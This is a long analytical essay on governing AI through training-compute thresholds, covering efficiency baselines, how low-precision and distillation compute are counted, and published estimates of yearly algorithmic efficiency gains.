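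The analogy with price indexes is limited because a compute threshold is itself a level. The level of a price index hardly matters, since people mostly use the index to see how fast prices are changing. *Chain-type indexes*, a definition from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, notes that the choice of reference period doesn't affect the movements of a chain-type index, so statisticians can set any year to 100. But redefining a compute threshold's unit while keeping the same number changes who has to report.

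Price statisticians can also update their baselines more slowly. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, a manual chapter on consumer price indexes, recommends updating weights at least every five years and, ideally, collecting prices for the old and new baskets side by side for a whole year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they become 243 times as efficient in five years. Heim and Koessler suggest examining a compute threshold at least every couple of months. A regulator could hardly change its reference method that often, but it could keep the same reference for a year or two and publish updated efficiency gains in between.

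### Whether to move the number down or up

Restating the threshold correctly keeps the rule at the same level of capability, but the rule then covers more and more developers. California's Senate Bill 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. At that price per operation, the threshold of 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP in the first table corresponds to a training run of about $6 million. If chip prices also halved, the run would cost about $3 million, which many startups and some universities could afford.

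Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible dilemma for regulators. If compute needs fall and the threshold stays the same, it will correspond to ever more capable models, which is a reason to lower it. But the duty will also fall on a growing number of developers with few resources, and the regulator will have more reports than it can examine, which are reasons to raise it. Cheaper hardware adds only to the second concern, because it lets more developers reach the threshold without making models at the threshold more capable. Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator who raises the threshold to address that concern accepts more risk in exchange for a lighter burden.

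They also argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may get better at defending itself, making a given capability less dangerous. But their list of relevant factors includes the number and abilities of malicious actors, which could grow. If the same capability became more dangerous over time, the limit would not hold, and the threshold would have to fall faster than efficiency improves.

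Current proposals would move compute thresholds in both directions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Anthropic wants 10^25 in the United States, where the state laws use 10^26. If both proposals succeeded, the EU and the United States would swap thresholds.

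An efficiency baseline can separate two decisions that a raw threshold combines. The first is technical, and concerns what number in the new units corresponds to the old level of capability. The second, which the baseline can't settle, is whether that level is still right and whether small developers should be exempt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for making it possible to pause AI development, suggests using capability tests to recalibrate the number, but leaves open how an expert panel would choose a new one. It would make sense to publish the restated number first and then justify any departure from it. A regulator that wanted to spare small developers could still raise the threshold, but it would have to say by how much.

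### Who gains from a revision

Two of the three hypothetical developers from the first section show why silent loosening might meet little resistance. Alder used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and baseline methods. Birch used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a method five times as efficient. Both were above the threshold of 10^26. If the regulator makes Birch's method the reference and keeps the threshold at 10^26, Birch drops below it. So does Alder, provided the rule allows gains below 1, because its older method now has a gain of one fifth and its effective compute is 2.4 × 10^25. Neither developer has to report any longer, so neither has a reason to complain. The public loses information, but few people follow changes to reference methods.

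If the regulator restates the threshold as 2 × 10^25, Alder and Birch are still covered and Cedar, the developer with the weakest model, is still exempt. The choice of reference method then makes no difference to any of them, so they would argue about the size of the factor instead, and Birch would want a small one. If tests put its method's gain at 3 instead of 5, the new threshold would be 3.3 × 10^25, and Birch, with 3 × 10^25, would fall below it and be exempt. Alder would still be covered, because the same tests would put its effective compute at 4 × 10^25. Birch could seek a small factor by favoring tests at low compute, where a scale-dependent gain is smaller, or benchmarks on which its method helps little.

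Before any revision, Birch benefits instead from keeping its method unmeasured. A regulator that doesn't know about the method will assume a gain of 1 and count only 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the method is measured, Birch has to report, and a leak of the result could expose part of its technical lead to competitors. Birch therefore does best if the regulator never measures the method, or declares it standard without changing the threshold, and worst if the regulator measures it while the old reference is still in force.

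These incentives have limits. A method that cuts the cost of a large training run by 80% is probably worth far more than relief from a reporting duty, so Birch is unlikely to give it to competitors just to make it standard. It is more likely to argue that a method its competitors have already discovered is now ordinary. Regulators in other fields have had to devise tests for whether a method is ordinary, and much of the evidence would come from the developers themselves. A developer would have much more reason to fight over a factor of two if the law required a license for training above the threshold, or banned it.

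*The Role of Compute Thresholds* lists pressure from developers as one influence on how regulators update thresholds. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political and economic power and to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation. But large companies won't always want a looser rule. If a company's models are far above any likely threshold, it has little to gain from raising the threshold, and lowering it would impose costs on smaller rivals.

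### Where no revision helps

All of this assumes that a regulator can find the training runs its threshold covers. That assumption is less likely to hold as the threshold falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* concludes that inspectors can detect training to a given level of capability only if the amount of monitored compute grows or is large from the start.

Barnett considers a strict regime in which governments prohibit training above a compute threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. As algorithms improve, developers may be able to train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold allows, and governments must then lower the threshold. They can do that as long as the training still needs a monitored cluster, but the same progress eventually lets someone train such a model on a small cluster that nobody monitors.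 In Barnett's limiting case, a single consumer graphics chip is enough, and governing AI through compute would likely be infeasible.

One A100, the data-center chip described in the first section, could carry out about 10^22 FLOP in a year at its rated speed. If 10^26 FLOP marked the dangerous level today, seven fourfold revisions would bring the threshold below 10^22. With threefold efficiency gains each year, the threshold would fall that far in a little over eight years, and with sixtyfold gains, in a little over two. It could take much longer, since some gains shrink at smaller scales and nobody knows whether the recent pace will continue.

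Even if the restated threshold were still accurate, it would apply to anyone who could run one such chip for a year. That would include many people doing nothing dangerous, and the regulator would have no practical way to find the few who were. Barnett's regime would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and he classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

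## Counting computation on different chips and in different number formats

Raw compute is easier to measure than an efficiency gain, but it still depends on conventions. The A100's rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit numbers. Newer chips get much of their extra speed from using numbers with fewer bits, so a regulator has to decide whether an operation on 4-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers. It also has to decide which of a developer's operations to count toward a given model.

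### Three ways to count the same run

A chip stores each number as a string of bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, and four bits only 16. Developers have moved from 32-bit training to 16-bit and 8-bit, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can carry out per second, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series from the European Commission's research service. Using fewer bits also increases rounding error, which can build up over a long training run.

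Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations in any number format, according to the formula in the first section. The simplest convention is to count all operations equally, regardless of format.

Another convention weights each operation by its bit length. US export controls on AI chips do this with total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that exporters calculate it for every bit length and use the highest value. An A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the 4,800 at which data-center chips need a regular license for export to certain countries. Its successor, the H100, scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. The H100 scores about the same with 8-bit numbers, because its speed doubles when the bit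 length halves. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its review of some exports to China for chips that score below 21,000. If a regulator applied the same weighting to training, with a 16-bit operation as the unit, a 4-bit operation would count as a quarter of a unit.

The third convention expresses a training run in hours on a standard chip, such as the H100. An H100 running at half its rated 16-bit speed does about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 56 million H100-hours. A developer using other chips multiplies its chip-hours by those chips' rated 16-bit speed divided by the H100's.

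| Format of the run | Every operation equal | Weighted by bit length | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 67 million |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 34 million |
| 4-bit | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 17 million |
| Threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 56 million |

Counting all operations equally puts all three runs above the threshold, while the other conventions put only the 16-bit run above it. The last two columns agree because the example assumes that speed doubles exactly each time the number of bits is halved, and that every run keeps its chips equally busy. A developer that used its chips less efficiently would need more hours for the same number of operations.

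H100-equivalents also depend on the format in which the regulator compares the chips. A new chip might be 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits and also do 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 can't. In their fastest formats, the new chip might run at 10 times the H100's 16-bit speed, and the H100 at twice its own 16-bit speed. The new chip would then be worth 2.5 H100s if the regulator compared them at 16 bits, and 5 if it compared them in their fastest formats. One advantage of a reference chip over a reference algorithm is that nobody has to keep it running, because the regulator needs only its data sheet.

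### How much a 4-bit operation is worth

The best convention for a capability threshold depends on how well models trained in low precision perform. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a trillion tokens each in Nvidia's 4-bit format and compared them with 16-bit versions. The 4-bit versions had a higher final training loss, by less than 1.2% for a model with 8 billion parameters and less than 0.81% for a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion. Repeated runs differed by at most 0.06%, so the gaps are unlikely to be noise.

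The last 15% of each network's layers stayed in 16-bit format, so these runs were not purely 4-bit. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the smaller model in 4-bit format, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of 4-bit recipes also took well over 150 billion tokens to settle, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on short tests to judge a number format.

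In a longer run by Nvidia, described in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit format closely tracked an 8-bit version in loss and had comparable accuracy on most benchmarks. Erben and colleagues report that 32-bit training is only marginally better than 16-bit for the same number of operations. The evidence here comparing 8-bit with 16-bit is indirect, but the gap is probably smaller than the roughly 1% that Agrusa and colleagues found for 4-bit. All of these results come from fairly small models. Nvidia's run took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

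Reducing loss by 1% takes a lot of compute. On method A's curve from the second section, closing a gap of 0.81% takes about 18% more compute, and closing a gap of 1.2% takes about 27% more. If half of the measured loss were irreducible, the figures would be 38% and 61%. Across these cases, a 4-bit operation would be worth somewhere between 60% and 85% of a 16-bit one. The curve is invented, so this is only a rough guide, but counting the operations equally (100%) comes closer to that range than weighting them by bit length (25%).

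Weighting would also let developers cut their reported compute by changing format, with little loss of capability. And it would require them to log the format of every layer. If 15% of the operations in the 4-bit run were really 16-bit, its weighted total would be about 4.4 × 10^25 instead of 3 × 10^25.

With an efficiency baseline, the choice of counting rule matters less than it appears to in the table. Suppose a 4-bit operation is worth 80% of a 16-bit one, and the reference method uses 16-bit numbers. Under equal counting, the 4-bit run has a raw compute of 1.2 × 10^26 and a gain of 0.8. Under bit-length weighting, it has a raw compute of 3 × 10^25 and a gain of 3.2. Its effective compute is 9.6 × 10^25 either way. But combining the raw compute from one convention with the gain from the other gives a wrong figure, either 2.4 × 10^25 or 3.8 × 10^26. A baseline therefore has to specify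 both its counting rule and the number format of its reference method.

### The Commission's convention

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopts equal counting, whatever the precision. Developers can estimate compute from the model's architecture or from hardware use:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

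Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The number format still matters in this formula, because peak speed depends on it. In the guidance's example, a run of 370,000 H100-hours comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the 16-bit peak speed and 50% utilization. If the run had used 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, the correct figure would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

An estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgment. Erben and colleagues compared architecture-based and hardware-based estimates for 23 models and found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both and that the regulator average them, but the Commission lets developers use either method.

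Counting all operations equally works less well when a new format changes the operation itself. BitNet, a design for networks with 1-bit parameters, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the usual formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a network, which would reduce the example run's total to about 3 × 10^24. But they base that figure on the energy saved rather than the number of operations avoided, so using it amounts to weighting operations by energy. Separately, a law that counts only floating-point operations would, if read literally, miss a model trained with integers.

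### Which operations belong to the model

Whether a developer has to count the work that led up to the final training run can matter more than the number format. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven rules:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that a developer spends on a project before the final system.
2. Exclude what went into existing resources that are openly available, except perhaps those the developer itself released recently, for example in the previous six months.
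3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, if it doesn't also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the duty.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

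Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned about distillation. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3. They supported the Commission's draft guidelines, which counted the compute used to train such "teacher" models, but the final version excludes it.

In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute defines training compute through a "compute causal graph". A computation counts if changing its result could have changed the model's output. The count goes back through the data and any models that produced it, and stops where a human significantly changed the input. A distilled model's total therefore includes its teacher's training, but not trials that people looked at and discarded. If AI agents chose which trials to keep, the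 discarded ones would seem to count too, and the graph could include much of the computation a laboratory uses for research.

Erben and colleagues use a narrower definition. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They exclude reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals include it.

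A hypothetical example shows how much these rules differ. A developer trains a large teacher model, uses it to generate private training data, and releases a smaller model trained on that data. The developer also runs some experiments that fail.

| Activity | Compute (FLOP) | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the released model | 8 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
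| Generating the private data | 10^24 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 2 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Total counted | | 9 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |

The released model is just below the EU threshold of 10^25 under the Commission's rules, but almost eight times the threshold under Casper and colleagues' rules. The Commission does close one gap in the second row. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. But the developer doesn't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

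Reinforcement learning makes it more important to have a rule for which computation to count, because generating attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so counting only the training would leave out more than 99% of the compute. Their rule includes the search because the moves depend on the model's current state. The Commission's general rule, to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, also suggests including it. But the Commission excludes the training of reward models, which score the attempts.

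Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, makes three objections to simply adding up pre-training and post-training compute. First, a FLOP can improve a model much more at one stage than at another. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, after reasoning training that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. However, Epoch AI is not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more computation to answer. Second, the sum leaves out the compute used for distillation, synthetic data and reward models. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large amount of it, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. Third, a deployed model's abilities also depend on its tools and on how much computation it can use to answer.

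An efficiency baseline partly solves this problem. If a regulator estimates effective compute by testing the finished model, a productive stage of training, or a teacher that nobody counted, shows up as a larger efficiency gain. The tests must still allow for tools and thinking time, as the second section explained. But a forecast made before training is only as accurate as the compute count it uses. A developer whose last model had no teacher would badly underestimate the effective compute of a distilled one. Itemized reports would help because a regulator could see which activities had changed. CSET has urged standards bodies such as the US agency NIST to develop common rules for recording compute, much like the accounting rules that let investors compare companies' finances.

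### Why better chips are not better algorithms

Better hardware changes who can afford a training run but, unlike better algorithms, doesn't change what a given amount of compute can do. Heim and Koessler use this distinction to criticize the AI Act, which lists "increased hardware efficiency" alongside algorithmic improvements as a reason for the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds. The Act doesn't specify whether either should raise or lower the thresholds, although cheaper chips are at most a reason to raise them. Heim and Koessler therefore call the reference to hardware ambiguous and suspect a misunderstanding.

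Low-precision chips blur this distinction slightly, because part of their speed comes from a change in the training method. But the distinction still holds under the Commission's method, which counts all operations equally, because 4-bit arithmetic makes each operation cheaper and, if anything, slightly less useful. If the Commission weighted operations by bit length instead, each counted unit would yield more capability as developers moved to shorter numbers, and the Act's reference to hardware would make more sense.

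### Thresholds in money

A threshold in dollars depends on a hardware baseline, because someone has to convert compute into cost. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 converted compute at the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount would have gotten the same figure as one that paid the full rate.

Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At the speed used above, a 16-bit run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million, which is over the bill's $100 million threshold. The same run costs $56 million if the rental price falls to $1, or if the developer switches to 8-bit numbers and gets twice the speed. Either change alone would let a developer carry out almost 1.8 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. Better hardware therefore loosens a cost threshold automatically, and better algorithms loosen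 it further, because each dollar's worth of operations then produces a more capable model.

SB 1047 required a model to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost threshold, so falling prices would have made the 10^26 figure irrelevant. Casper and colleagues would apply the duty to a model that exceeds either one. They argue that developers can trade spending for compute and vice versa, because human-written data is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. Under their rule, a model over the compute threshold would be covered even if chips became cheaper, but low cost would no longer exempt a small firm that became able to afford 10^26 operations.

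## Estimates of efficiency gains from published models

Once a regulator has settled how to count compute, it needs to know how fast developers' gains over a fixed baseline grow. The easiest evidence to obtain is the public record of models' release dates, test scores and, where developers disclose it or outsiders can estimate it, training compute. According to a February 2026 review by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, estimates of efficiency gains based on that record range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. A compute threshold would stay meaningful for years at the lowest rate but would become outdated within months at the highest.

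### Two ways to read the record

One method estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given test score falls. A researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and then notes each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line fitted through those records gives the yearly fall in compute. If the first model took 10^25 FLOP and another reached the same score 18 months later with 10^24, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 4.6 per year.

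This method requires few assumptions, but each line is based on only a few models, and short gaps between releases can produce absurd rates. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded monthly, that fivefold reduction would be 5^12, or about 240 million times, over a year.

The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. In its simplest form,

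capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* rises over time as methods improve. Dividing the yearly rise in *b* by *k* gives the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. This estimate depends heavily on *k*, which is hard to estimate because newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

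### The early estimates and a correction

Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study compared the compute needed to train different models to the same level of performance. OpenAI reported that training an image-recognition network to the accuracy of AlexNet, released in 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Efficiency improved faster on other tasks, with the compute needed for a given quality of English-to-French translation falling 61-fold in three years.

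*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is the standard reference for language models and uses the statistical method. It covers only pre-training and draws on about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested for how well they predict standard collections of text. The researchers started with a scaling law in which loss depends on a model's parameters and training tokens, then multiplied both parameters and tokens by factors that grow at constant yearly rates. They tried about 90 versions of this formula and chose one that predicted the loss of held-out models well. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 22,000-fold.

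Its formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption can bias the result if a developer's choice of compute depends on the quality of its methods.

For example, suppose that ten times as much compute really adds 10 points to a test score. Over a year, leading models use ten times as much compute and gain 20 points. Compute accounts for 10 of those points and better methods for the other 10, so the true efficiency gain is tenfold. But if the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, models with ten times the compute might score 15 points higher within any one year. The statistical model would then attribute 15 of the 20 points to compute and only 5 to better methods, and the estimated gain would be only about 2.2-fold.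 If the developers with the best methods instead use less compute than others, so that ten times the compute seems to add only 5 points, the estimated gain would be 1,000-fold.

The estimates can therefore be too high or too low. Ho accepts that the objection is potentially devastating and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study found.

### Catching up and moving ahead

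Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the line-fitting method to models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a line at every fifth point on the index. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that Scher weighted by judgment. After considering other research, Scher estimates an overall rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

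The separate lines range from about 2 times a year at 50 points to 30,000 times a year at 45. The 45-point line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but training methods did not improve that much in a week. A critic in the comments argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also used a lot of compute, accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median of 16, and the critic withdrew the claim.

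The critic's other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and newer reasoning models make up for limited training compute by using more compute to answer. Both practices make progress look faster than it is.

The three lines that run for more than two years are probably the most reliable. They fall 16-fold, 11-fold and 9-fold a year. The first two may be too steep, because the dataset has few weak early models, so GPT-4 appears as the first to reach scores that cheaper models had probably reached already. The third line is for a score of 20 points, close to GPT-4's actual score of 21.5, so 9-fold a year is the safest figure.

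Scher notes that these are rates of catching up with a capability that some model already has. Followers have an advantage because they can train on the leader's outputs and know that the goal is achievable. These rates are relevant to a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability, because the regulator wants to know how soon others can reach that level with less compute. But they are the wrong measure for the effective compute of a new leading model, which depends on how much compute the old method would have needed to reach a level that nobody ever reached with it.

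Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, come closer to estimating that second quantity. No single benchmark stays useful for long, so they used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. They estimated *k* only from models that shared a training recipe, which avoids much of the problem Whitfill identified. For leading models, excluding distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

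The weak point is again *k*, which comes from just twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models alone give a gain of 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give about 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues also had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale, so they assumed that it doesn't. As a check, they tried the line-fitting method, which gave a median of around 10 times a year, with individual results from 2 to 400.

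### How far developers differ

As the first section explained, the case for a baseline depends on how much developers differ in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from public data. It fits a statistical model to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Unlike the 2024 study, it includes a separate term for each major developer.

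Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, or by a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. Differences between developers could be larger. Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as a comparison group of small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently as the same group. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

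If these gaps are real, no single raw compute threshold can treat developers equally. But the largest gaps appear among smaller models, far below any current threshold. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to the amount of compute. Their coefficients imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as the small developers, but the margins of error are so wide that there could be no advantage at all. It is therefore still unclear whether such gaps exist for the companies that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is most likely to cover.

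### The choice of test

Estimates also depend on the chosen level of performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that in image recognition, the estimated pace of efficiency gains can vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one, because early models might need almost unlimited compute to match the best recent ones.

Estimated gains also depend on the subject tested. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found shared progress of 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. Limits fitted to older models still described newer ones well on four of six benchmarks, while the limit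 in mathematics kept rising. These results seem hard to reconcile with tenfold yearly gains. However, the test measures the share of models that exceed the limit, so a few exceptionally efficient models could be far above it without changing the result much.

Some of the most widely quoted figures concern the cost of running a finished model, not of training it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running models on benchmarks from April 2024 to late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the part due to better algorithms, the paper looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep profit margins low, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year. Across all models, the price fell 31-fold a year at the highest scores and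 1.7-fold at the lowest.

The result is close to the threefold estimate for pre-training, but partly by coincidence. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it, for example by training a small model for much longer. Prices can therefore fall while training compute rises, so a regulator can't use price data to update a training threshold.

### How quickly a threshold ages

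Ho's best guess from these and other studies is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

Work from later in 2026 has not narrowed the range. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) averaged four estimates to get about 2.5 times a year, and noted that the sources differ by an order of magnitude. This lower figure is mainly meant to describe how efficiently AI systems run. Half its weight comes from *The Price of Progress*, and it also includes an estimate of only 9% a year, which leaves out every improvement that grows with scale.

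The table applies different rates of efficiency gain to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Each entry is the raw compute that would later be enough for the capability that first required 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
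| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The two-year figure in the last row is the least credible. Each of Scher's lines that fell faster than 20-fold a year covered less than 14 months, so there is no evidence that such a rate can last for two years. Even Ho's narrower range is too wide for setting a legal number. After two years, the restated threshold would be 2.5 × 10^25 if efficiency doubled each year and 4 × 10^22 if it rose 50-fold each year, a difference of more than 600-fold.

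The estimates are more useful for checking whether a proposed correction is large enough. The US figure of 10^26 dates from October 2023, a little over three years ago. The equivalent today would be about 1.2 × 10^25 if efficiency has doubled every year since then, or about 3 × 10^24 if it has tripled. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would therefore offset gains of about 2 times a year, at the bottom of Ho's range.

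### Better data or better algorithms

A tenfold yearly gain implies that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, because the two designs aren't that different. Two possible explanations are that some improvements save more compute at larger scales and that much of the gain comes from better training data.

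Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, pay experts to write new material and generate synthetic data aimed at particular skills. Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and used 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's training, so they record this saving as an efficiency gain.

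*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, takes this argument further, estimating that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The author tests the idea on nanochat, an open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. The author thinks a plausible breakdown of that saving is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data.

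Only the last two would reduce a count of operations, together by a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 a year. These factors are illustrative rather than measured, because the author has no experience of training language models and chose them to fit the total. But Patel and Han's small-scale experiments also found a larger gain from data than from training recipes.

Ho is not convinced that data explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. But Scher notes that it is often unclear from public information whether a model was distilled, so those exclusions are unreliable.

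The dispute matters for the choice of reference data in a baseline. Suppose a developer has the advantages in the nanochat example and trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. If the baseline includes a fixed older dataset, the developer's gain is 40 and its effective compute is 4 × 10^26, above a reporting threshold of 10^26. If the regulator instead runs the reference algorithm on the developer's own data, the gain is 5 and the effective compute is 5 × 10^25, so the developer doesn't have to report. A regulator that chose the second kind of baseline would lower its threshold too far if it used the rates in the table, because they combine gains from algorithms and data.

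### What published models cannot show

The data are weakest for the companies that matter most to a regulator. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, and outsiders' estimates can differ by a factor of 20. Mertens and colleagues use a figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, while a commenter on Scher's post estimates around 2 × 10^26.

An error of that size can change a study's conclusions. If the higher figure is right, compute grew 5,000-fold from the best model in Mertens and colleagues' first period to GPT-4.5, which can explain the entire improvement in score. If the lower one is right, it grew about 250-fold, which by their formula would explain only about three-quarters of the improvement. Scale still mattered most when they repeated the analysis without the least certain estimates, but doing so excluded large proprietary models.

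Leaving models out also causes errors. Scher's dataset has no usable compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. Including it could have made that line much less steep. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, and there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend. The estimates are therefore least informative about post-training, where developers have recently concentrated.

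Even with perfect compute figures, researchers could not tell why one model is more efficient than another. A low figure could reflect a better optimizer, a private dataset or a teacher model whose compute was not counted, and developers keep all of these secret. A fixed baseline also requires knowing how an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it. Published models don't show this, so researchers can find out only by training models with the old method themselves.

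## What controlled training experiments show

In a controlled experiment, a researcher trains models that differ in one known respect and compares the compute they need to reach the same loss. This separates the effect of a method from the private data and undisclosed compute that complicate comparisons between published models. These experiments are expensive, which limits their scale. The most detailed such study used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and its largest runs took about a billionth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the US state laws.

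### Gains that do not multiply

In that study, Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions reached.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
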